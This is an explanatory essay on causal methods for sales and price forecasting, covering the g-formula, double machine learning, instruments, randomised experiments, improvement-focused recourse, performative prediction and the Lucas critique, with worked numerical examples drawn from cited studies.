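A price outside the range of past prices is an extreme case. In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026), Iyer trained models on simulated price cuts of 10% to 40% and then tested them on deeper ones. Sales curves that agree within the training range can differ widely beyond it. In one set of stores, a 20% cut multiplied sales by 1.75 and a 60% cut by 9.9. In another, a 20% cut had the same effect, but the response levelled off and a 60% cut only doubled sales. LightGBM can't extend a trend beyond the prices in its training data, and it predicted only a tenth of the true gain from 60% cuts.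 A standard constant-elasticity formula extended the trend too far, predicting 16.8 times the true gain in the stores where the response levelled off.

The third assumption is that an action in one place doesn't change outcomes elsewhere, which statisticians call no interference. Suppose a chain runs a discount in one of its two shops. That shop sells ten more units, but four of them are to customers who would otherwise have gone to the other shop. Comparing the shops gives a difference of 14 units, although the chain has gained only six. Competing products and a rival's response can distort a comparison in the same way. The chain can check for this by looking at sales of similar products and sales at nearby shops, or by comparing shops that are too far apart to share customers.

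### Promotions that respond to last week's sales

Many shops run a promotion because the previous week was slow. Last week's sales then affect both this week's promotion and this week's sales, so the analysis has to adjust for them. But an earlier promotion may also have affected last week's sales, and holding those sales fixed removes part of that promotion's effect from the estimate.

Suppose that a shop tosses a coin to decide on a promotion in week 1. With a promotion, the week has an 80% chance of being good; without one, it has a 40% chance. In week 2 the shop runs a promotion after 90% of slow weeks but only 10% of good ones. Buying forms habits, so sales in week 2 depend on how week 1 went:

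| Week 1 | Week 2 sales without a promotion | Week 2 sales with a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 130 |
| Slow | 90 | 100 |

The statistician James Robins developed a formula for such sequences, called the g-formula. For two periods it is

E[Y given do(A₁ := a₁, A₂ := a₂)] = sum over l of P(L = l given A₁ = a₁) × E[Y given A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

A₁ and A₂ are the promotions in the two weeks, L is how week 1 went, and Y is sales in week 2. The first factor lets the first promotion change week 1, and the second factor compares second promotions only after similar first weeks. (If the first promotion had also depended on earlier conditions, the formula would need to be applied separately for each set of conditions and the results averaged.)

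With promotions in both weeks, average sales in week 2 are 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124. With none, they are 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 90 = 102. Two simpler comparisons give very different answers:

| Method | Effect of two promotions on sales in week 2 |
|---|---|
| Compare the recorded cases with two promotions and with none | −6.5 |
| The same, but only after equally good first weeks | +10 |
| g-formula | +22 |

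The first method makes promotions look harmful because the shop seldom runs a second promotion unless the first has failed. The second method corrects this but leaves out the 12 units that the first promotion adds by making a good week more likely. The g-formula also requires the assumptions above to hold at each step. For example, if the shop never ran promotions after good weeks, its records would not contain the figure of 130.

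Adding a promotion to an early week of the input window but leaving the following weeks' sales unchanged is an example of the second mistake. Kinjo's program avoids this within the period it edits, because it feeds each predicted value into the next prediction. This resembles the g-formula, except that it uses a single predicted value where the g-formula sums over the possible values. The two methods give the same average in a linear model, but may not in a nonlinear one.

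Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, built this kind of feedback into a simulation for the online fashion retailer Zalando. Each week, a pricing rule used the average demand of the previous four weeks to estimate when an article would sell out. It lowered the price by 10% of the starting price if stock would be left over at the end of the season, and raised it by 10% if the article would sell out early. Discounts were therefore largest when seasonal demand was low. An ordinary forecasting model had trouble separating the effect of discounts from the effect of the season, so the researchers used a method that models the pricing decisions as well as the sales.

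### Adjusting for recorded causes

The method is called double machine learning. Dillon and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the action from its possible common causes with the outcome.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same causes.
3. Estimate how the unexplained part of the outcome changes with the unexplained part of the action.

Suppose the seasonal shop now records the season and each week randomly raises or lowers its price by £1. In the high season, the first two models predict a price of £24 and sales of 112. The shop sells 114 units at £23 and 110 at £25, so each extra pound reduces sales by two. The effect is the same in the slow season, with 90 sales at £15 and 86 at £17. If the shop still didn't record the season, the same £1 variation would hardly correct the estimated slope, which would be +2.7.

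In the subscription example of Dillon and colleagues, advertising has no effect on renewals, but the company spends most on heavy users, who tend to renew anyway, so the prediction model finds a positive relationship between advertising and renewal. Double machine learning, given the recorded data on usage and product upgrades, correctly finds no evidence of an effect. It can't correctly estimate the effect of discounts, because the records don't show how much customers need the product. The prediction model did estimate the effect of the economy correctly, because in the simulation the economy was unrelated to the other causes of renewal. Dillon and colleagues advise deciding first whether the task is to predict or to change something, and adjusting only for variables that the action doesn't affect. In the two-week example, adjusting for week 1 sales broke this rule for the first promotion.

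Goldman and Quistorff (2018), in *Pricing Engine*, released software that combines the method with sales forecasts. Schultz and colleagues later built a version from neural networks, which calculates

forecast = predicted sales × ((1 − planned discount) / (1 − expected discount))^elasticity

The expected discount is the one the shop would usually give in those circumstances. Suppose the model predicts 100 sales at an expected discount of 20%, and the elasticity is −2. If the shop plans a 30% discount instead, the forecast is 100 × (0.7/0.8)⁻² = 131.

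In the simulation, the researchers adapted this formula to a linear price effect. The average error for sales under new discounts was 12.4 units, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary neural network. Without the model that predicts the discount, the error rose to 20.5, so adding only a price effect to a sales forecast was less accurate than using the ordinary network.

They then tested the method on Zalando's Cyber Week, when discounts are unusually large. They ran the test twice, once with earlier Cyber Weeks and the weeks around them removed from the training data, and once with those weeks left in. The table shows forecast errors, where lower is better, weighted by the articles' recommended prices.

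| Year | Earlier Cyber Weeks removed: causal method / ordinary network | Earlier Cyber Weeks included: causal method / ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5 / 80.0 | 60.0 / 54.7 |
| 2020 | 65.9 / 88.1 | 62.5 / 57.4 |
| 2019 | 63.6 / 63.2 | 61.9 / 57.3 |

With unfamiliar discounts, the causal method was much better in two of the three years, but with familiar ones it was slightly worse in all three. This makes sense, because an ordinary network can use everything that usually accompanies a discount as long as the shop keeps discounting in the same way. Cyber Week is not a clean test of the effect of price, though, because shoppers arrive expecting bargains, and demand would differ from that of an ordinary week even at ordinary prices. The researchers also leave out competitors' prices. They say that they aim to improve forecasts and don't assume that they have adjusted for every common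 cause.

A much larger comparison shows what can happen when the adjustment is incomplete. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of 7.3 million users each. Facebook had randomly divided the users into a test group, which could see the advertisement, and a control group, which could not, so the effect could be estimated reliably. The researchers then tried to estimate the same effect without the control group, by comparing people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. They adjusted for over 5,000 recorded characteristics, including interests, past activity and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond.

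The reported figures are median lifts. Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement increases an outcome among the people who see it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

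The errors are large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a campaign costs £2,000 and reaches people who would otherwise make 1,000 purchases, each bringing £20 in profit. A 24% lift would add 240 purchases, for a net gain of £2,800, while a 5% lift would add only 50, for a net loss of £1,000.

Gordon and colleagues regard this mainly as a problem with the data. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show through a new auction each time, using information that changes constantly and that it usually doesn't keep. People who see an advertisement are therefore more likely to buy than people who don't, for reasons that even 5,000 characteristics don't capture. Moakler works at Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the researchers had more data than an advertiser could get, so an advertiser would probably do no better. The sample includes only companies that chose to run experiments, and other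 companies may get different results. A shop's prices could be easier to analyse if a few people set them by rules they can explain.

### Price changes that come from outside

When the common causes are missing from the records, economists look for an instrument, a variable that changes the price, is unrelated to hidden demand, and affects sales only through the price. A change in a product's wholesale cost is a common candidate.

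Suppose that wholesale costs raise or lower the seasonal shop's price by £4, and that this is equally likely in both seasons.

| Season (unrecorded) | Wholesale cost | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | £28 | 104 |
| High | Low | £20 | 120 |
| Slow | High | £20 | 80 |
| Slow | Low | £12 | 96 |

The average price is £24 and average sales are 92 when the cost is high, compared with £16 and 108 when the cost is low. Dividing the difference in sales by the difference in price gives the true effect, −16/8 = −2, without any information about the season.

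Adding the wholesale cost to the forecasting model as an input makes its estimate of the price effect worse. A model that uses only the price learns a slope of +0.5. With the cost included, the model compares weeks that had the same cost, and those weeks differ only by season, so the slope returns to +3. The forecasts become perfect, however, because the price and the cost together determine the season.

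The correct input is the part of the price that the cost doesn't explain. In the table, the average price is £24 when the cost is high and £16 when it is low, so this remainder is +4 in the high season and −4 in the slow one. All four rows then fit

sales = 100 + 5 × remainder − 2 × (price − 20)

and the coefficient of the price is right. To predict the effect of a new price, the manager changes the price and leaves the remainder alone.

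Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated stores. The table shows the results for the foundation model TabPFN.

| Extra inputs | Error in the forecast | Error in the effect of a price change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 9.4% |
| The part of the price that the instruments don't explain | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| The instruments themselves | 32.9% | 19.3% |

Predicting that a price change has no effect would have given an error of 14.4%. Adding the instruments as inputs increased the error in the price effect for all six models that could take them, while adding the unexplained part of the price reduced it for five of the six. Double machine learning with instruments had the lowest error, 4.6%.

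Those instruments met the conditions because the researchers designed the simulation that way. Instruments that meet them are harder to find in real data. When coffee beans become more expensive, rival shops raise their prices too, and some of their customers may come to this shop instead. The cost of beans then affects sales through rivals' prices as well as this shop's own, and the estimate will understate how much a price rise by this shop alone would reduce sales. An instrument that barely changes the price is also of little use, because small chance variations in the data can then change the estimate a great deal.

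### Randomised prices and campaigns

A shop can create its own instrument, rather than search for one, by tossing a coin to set prices. The price then can't depend on demand, even if no one has recorded the season. The same applies to advertising.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to show its advertisements beside their results. People who click on such an advertisement often buy something, but many were already looking for a place to buy it. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Advertisements shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because these people could click on the ordinary link to the site. With other search terms, the advertisements influenced new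 and infrequent users. But frequent users, whose purchases the advertisements didn't change, accounted for most of the cost, and the average return was negative.

Clicks on advertisements might be an excellent input for a forecasting model trained on eBay's records. A program that edited this input would recommend buying more clicks.

Experiments with prices are less common, but Dominick's ran some in the early 1990s. According to Iyer's summary, the chain raised or lowered regular prices by 10% in different stores, and the quantity sold changed by only about 3% over the following 16 weeks. Researchers who later reconstructed the experiments from the original documents could not replicate some of the published price changes, so the figure is open to some doubt. Still, it is far smaller than the usual response to a temporary discount. Iyer's simulation assumes that sales change by 2.5% for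 each 1% of a temporary discount, but by only 0.5% for each 1% change in the regular price. The neural network, which had learned mostly from temporary cuts, predicted a response to regular prices that was 4.7 to 6.5 times the true one. It overestimated the response even when the simulated merchants had scheduled their promotions at random. A chain therefore learns little about the effect of a permanent price change by randomising its weekend discounts.

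Experiments also need a lot of data. Suppose a shop switches at random between £19 and £21, the true difference in weekly sales is four units, and sales vary by about 20 units from week to week for other reasons. The shop would need about 400 weeks, nearly eight years, before the difference was twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for telling an effect from chance. A chain of 40 similar shops could collect as much data in ten weeks if their sales varied independently. But even very large experiments can be inconclusive: in the Facebook experiments, about 40% of the results for final steps such as purchases were not statistically significant, despite the millions of users.

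If customers move between nearby shops, a change at one shop can affect sales at another. The chain should then give all the shops in a region the same price or campaign and randomise by region. But 40 shops in four regions provide only four independent cases, and a festival in one region could distort the result.

Managers may also refuse to test prices they expect to lose money. A compromise is to randomise only a small share of decisions and stay within the usual range. Iyer tried this in the simulated stores where the response to discounts levels off, choosing promotions and price cuts of 10% to 40% at random for 5% of the product-weeks in the training data. LightGBM's typical error on new plans fell only from a factor of 2.4 to 2.3. For a neural network with built-in rules about prices, such as a rule that a deeper cut can't reduce sales, the error fell from a factor of 1.31 to 1.26.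 The random tests weakened the link between promotions and demand, but they included no cut deeper than 40%, so predictions for a 60% cut still depended on the shape of the curve each model assumed.

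## Changing the forecast and changing the outcome

A person can make exactly the suggested change to a model's input, and the output can move as planned, without any effect on the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, a shop that has measured the effect of its prices by experiment can still get bad advice if its program is designed to raise the forecast instead of sales.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) calls a change in the model's decision "acceptance" and a change in the real state behind it "improvement". In one example, a hospital uses vaccination and symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. An infected visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, which don't treat the infection. The paper calls this gaming the predictor.

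Knowing how the inputs affect one another doesn't prevent gaming. The minimal interventions of Karimi and colleagues account for an action's side effects on other inputs, but they are still chosen to change the model's decision. Taking cough drops would qualify as one because it really does remove the symptom, even though it doesn't cure the illness.

### Aiming at the real outcome

The longer version of the paper, *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), gives numbers for the example. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the others, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The trained model admits everyone without symptoms. Suppressing symptoms has a cost of 0.1 and getting vaccinated has a cost of 0.5, so a search for the lowest-cost way to be admitted recommends cough drops to everyone the model has turned away. About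 95% of these people are infected, and taking the cough drops changes the model's prediction for them from right to wrong.

Improvement-focused recourse replaces the condition on the model's decision with one on the outcome:

minimize cost(a; x), subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as being free of Covid, and γ is the lowest acceptable chance of reaching it. Only acting on a cause of Y can change Y, so the search never recommends treating a symptom.

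Like the methods of Karimi and colleagues for imperfect causal knowledge, it has an individual version and a group version. The individual one needs a full structural causal model, including an equation for the outcome, while the group one needs only the causal diagram, provided that there are no hidden confounders. In the hospital example, the group version gives vaccination a 91% chance of success. For an unvaccinated visitor with a cough, the example's equations imply an individual chance of 99.5%. The other 9% of people are healthy without the vaccine and ill with it, and someone who is unvaccinated and coughing is almost certainly not one of them. (The advice would have to be for a later visit, since a vaccination doesn't cure an infection.)

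People who improve also want the model to notice. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average score after the action equals the chance of improvement, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the score needed for acceptance. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, at least 90% of people get through. In the group version, an optimal ordinary model meets this condition if there are no hidden confounders, because acting on causes doesn't change what the inputs reveal about the outcome. In the individual version, the decision-maker needs a second model that also reads the person's earlier inputs and the action taken.

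The comparison used simulated people whose true equations were known. The table shows the average cost of the advice and the share of people whose real outcome was good after they followed it. Both causal methods used the individual version with a required probability of 95%.

| Setting | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, all causes of the outcome | 41%, cost 3.1 | 49%, cost 2.4 | 95%, cost 4.1 |
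| Three inputs, one an effect of the outcome | 17%, cost 2.3 | 23%, cost 2.2 | 96%, cost 3.3 |
| Programming skill | 0%, cost 1.3 | 0%, cost 0.1 | 98%, cost 11.2 |
| Covid screening | 0%, cost 0.6 | 0%, cost 0.5 | 95%, cost 2.0 |

With every method, the original model accepted at least 95% of people after they made the recommended changes. In the programming example, an employer predicts skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first two methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as recording more edits. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or more experience, which required about 100 times as much effort as the changes recommended by causal recourse.

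The methods had the correct causal model, so these results don't show how improvement-focused recourse would perform with estimated equations. The paper also says that other models of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance. But in its own tables, such models accepted about two-thirds of the people who followed causal recourse in the programming example and 99% in the Covid one.

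### Someone who wants only the loan

An applicant might reply that improvement is the bank's concern. The applicant wants a loan, and if an easy change to the application will secure it, advice to make a harder one looks bad. König and colleagues accept that gaming isn't always wrong, for instance when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Another exception arises in the hospital example, where about 5% of the visitors turned away have a cough but no Covid, so taking cough drops corrects a mistake.

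Their main reply is about what a lender can promise. If it promises to honour advice that doesn't make applicants more likely to repay, it commits itself to making wrong decisions. Without that promise, it may have changed its model by the time an applicant returns, and the applicant's effort is wasted. A real improvement, by contrast, will count in the applicant's favour under any accurate model.

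This is a good argument against spending two years on something that only looks like a qualification. It is much weaker against taking cough drops, which change the forecast before anyone can retrain the model. Borrowers also have their own reason not to change only the forecast, because someone who gets a loan by hiding a shaky budget still has to repay it.

### Extra stock for distributors

Sales forecasts can be manipulated too. Suppose a coffee company sells through distributors and forecasts from its own shipments, using the shop's formula of 40 + 0.6 × this week's figure. Consumers buy 100 cases a week, and the distributors reorder whatever they have sold. The sales director wants a forecast of 106, so he or she persuades the distributors to take 110 cases.

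The action reproduces the edit of +10 exactly, and the forecast rises to 106. But consumers still buy 100 cases, so the distributors start the next week with ten spare cases and order only 90. Shipments fall 16 short of the forecast, and the total for the two weeks is 200, the same as without the extra stock. Unlike coffee that customers buy early because of a discount, the extra stock is sitting unsold in a warehouse.

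Shipments are a symptom of consumer demand, as a cough is a symptom of Covid. Similarly, if good weeks in the shop follow one another only because demand lasts, every figure in the input window is a symptom of that demand. An improvement-focused search would then find nothing in the window worth changing. It would have to consider causes outside the model's inputs, such as a loyalty scheme that creates lasting demand.

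Loan applicants want a better score because the bank acts on it. A planner who forecasts for their own use gains nothing from a higher number alone. If the coffee company believes the forecast and roasts 106 cases, it will have 16 left over.

A planner may still want a higher forecast if somebody else acts on it. A higher forecast might earn the sales director a bonus or persuade a bank to extend credit, at the expense of whoever relies on the number. A planner may also know that the forecast is too low, perhaps because the model lacks information about next week's festival. Adjusting the forecast openly is then simpler and more honest than distorting the sales history. Finally, a planner may want a higher forecast because the forecast itself affects sales.

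### Forecasts that influence what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic app recommends a road it predicts will be clear and drivers crowd onto it.

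Sales forecasts are performative if head office gives more shelf space to products with higher forecasts. Suppose that

next week's sales = 60 + 0.4 × forecast

and that the shop retrains its model every week, so that each new forecast equals the latest sales. If a manager pushes the forecast up to 110, sales are 104. The next forecast is therefore 104, which leads to sales of 101.6, and then 100.64. The manager has sold some extra units, but the effect fades as the forecast returns to 100. That is the only forecast that comes true once people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to create gives the same model again.

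"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining settles at a stable model if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly, compared with how sharply the training loss penalises departures from the best fit. Otherwise it may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half, and 1 if it predicts less. Each retraining then flips the prediction between 1 and 0, much like an app that sends all drivers to whichever road was empty yesterday. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because another model might influence outcomes in a way that makes its own predictions more accurate.

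Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the influence is strong. In the linear case, each new prediction is

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. The shop has s = 60, β = 0.4 and δ = 0. Retraining settles if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any fixed amount of feedback.

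However, the forecast may settle at the wrong level. If β were 1.2, unpenalised forecasts would grow without limit. With δ at 1, they would settle at 75, but actual sales would then be 60 + 1.2 × 75 = 150, twice the forecast. Hardt proves that the predictions keep the right proportions between items, which may be enough to rank videos or products, but not for a shop to decide how much stock to order.

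Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, if that strength stays constant. The shop's forecast fell by 6 and then by 2.4, so the strength is 2.4/6, or 0.4. It could change if head office loses confidence in forecasts that prove too high. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes research on predictions whose influence changes as people lose trust in them because they are inaccurate.

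A forecast can affect only some of a model's inputs. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) gives the example of Covid forecasts, which may change how much people travel but can't change the age distribution.

### When many people take the same advice

A model's advice can also change the data it is later trained on. In the hospital example, the researchers retrained the model on equal numbers of visitors from before and after the cough drops. The new model rejected every unvaccinated visitor, whatever their symptoms. Under the example's equations, about 13% of the visitors originally turned away had been vaccinated, so the cough drops stopped working for the other 87%.

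König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, examine when advice on getting accepted by a model still works after people follow it and the model is retrained. They call the advice performatively valid if the retrained model accepts everyone whom the original would have accepted after following it, however many of the new records come from such people. In their main example, an employer's model favours applicants with a master's degree or a busy GitHub profile. People learn something from a degree, so it will probably go on counting in their favour. But applicants can use programs to generate GitHub activity, and if enough of them do, the retrained model will ignore it. People who built up a busy profile through real work then lose the benefit too.

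If there are no hidden confounders, only two things can make advice invalid:

- The advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome, even if the advice is to change a cause.

The second is less obvious. In their example, 55% of people with a degree are qualified for the job. The model rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have little ability to work independently, a trait that isn't recorded. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them are qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among graduates with GitHub activity drops to 43%, and a model that requires 50% rejects all graduates in that group.

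An individual search with a high γ would never have recommended the degree to people with an 18% chance of becoming qualified. But the group version could, because it would use the 55% average for everyone.

König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes of the outcome stays valid under either of two further conditions. One is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects take new random values after the action, like a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The other is that these influences stay the same and combine in a way that allows them to be inferred from the inputs equally well before and after the action, as in linear models with added noise.

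They tested this on five kinds of artificial data and on a causal model fitted to students' college grades. A third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In the grades test, retraining cut acceptance by nearly 80% for people who had followed nearest counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse. Retraining did not change acceptance for people who had followed improvement-focused advice in any of the tests. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often real advice would fail.

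The coffee maker would have the same problem. If distributors took extra stock and then cut their orders often enough, a retrained model would learn that low shipments follow high ones. It would then forecast a fall even when shipments had risen because more people were drinking the coffee.

### Retraining until the advice settles

If a lender expects applicants to respond, it can allow for this when it builds the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a lender whose score adds up the inputs x, each multiplied by a weight from a list w. An action changes the inputs and may also change the real outcome, both through linear causal equations. The lender recommends the action a that maximizes

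score after the action − (1/κ) × aᵀCa

where the matrix C gives the cost of changing each input, and a larger κ makes every change cheaper. The solution is

a* = (κ/2) · C⁻¹ · G · w

The matrix G contains the total effect of acting on each input, including the effects on other inputs. Suppose the score is income + 2 × savings, people save 30% of any extra income, and both are equally hard to change under C. One more unit of income raises the score by 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and one more unit of savings raises it by 2. If κ is 1, the lender recommends adding 0.8 to income and 1 to savings.

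This formula doesn't contain the applicant's current inputs, so everyone gets the same advice, however good their score already is. It also omits the action's effect on the real outcome, so the advice is still designed to raise the score. The advice becomes less open to gaming only if retraining shifts the weights towards inputs that matter for repayment.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that, with enough data, repeated retraining comes close to a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. That condition is harder to meet when actions are easier or have stronger causal effects, because both lead to larger changes in the data.

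They tested this on an artificial loan data set with seven inputs and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. On the Taiwanese data, full retraining converged within a few rounds at every κ they tried. On the loan data, it converged at small values of κ but not at 5, 10 or 15. Their theorem guaranteed convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001, so it is almost no help in predicting when retraining will work in practice.

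The stable models predicted better than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew with κ. But the researchers measured prediction error and which inputs changed, not how much of people's effort improved their real outcome. They also assumed the causal diagram and replaced the Taiwanese customers' recorded defaults with scores from a fitted model. The results therefore don't show that real borrowers would game the model less.

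### Customers who learn the new policy

Economists met a related problem before anyone retrained models automatically. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account in their decisions. In past data, for example, high inflation had gone with low unemployment. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, people could come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. *Marketing Models and the Lucas Critique* (van Heerde, Dekimpe and Putsis, 2004) quotes Lucas's conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

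Suppose a shop has run a £5 discount twice a year, and each one raised weekly sales from 100 to 110. A model would predict average sales of 105 if the shop ran the discount every second week. But regular customers would soon learn to wait for it. If sales settled at 88 in full-price weeks and 112 in discount weeks, the average would still be 100, and the shop would be giving away £5 on more than half of its sales.

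Van Heerde and colleagues argue that the critique matters in marketing when customers notice the change in policy, have a reason to respond and are able to. They think all three conditions held in October 2003, when the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn cut prices by up to 30% on more than 1,000 products and advertised the cuts widely. By contrast, few people understood mobile phone tariffs well enough to notice a change, and petrol prices at competing stations tended to move together, so drivers had no reason to switch.

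The evidence that this matters in practice is mixed. Van Heerde and colleagues report that studies of large economic policy changes had found almost no such evidence, although most economists accepted the theory. But they also cite two studies in which shoppers planned ahead even for ketchup purchases.

One remedy is to let the estimated effect of a promotion vary with how often the shop runs promotions. Van Heerde and colleagues point out that this estimated relationship has the same problem, because it may not hold at frequencies the shop has never tried.

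Randomising the discounts doesn't solve this either. An experiment with two discounts a year can correctly measure their effect on customers who expect two a year, which is enough to plan one more occasional discount. To learn the effect of a discount every second week, a chain would have to try that schedule in some regions and keep it going long enough for customers to notice.
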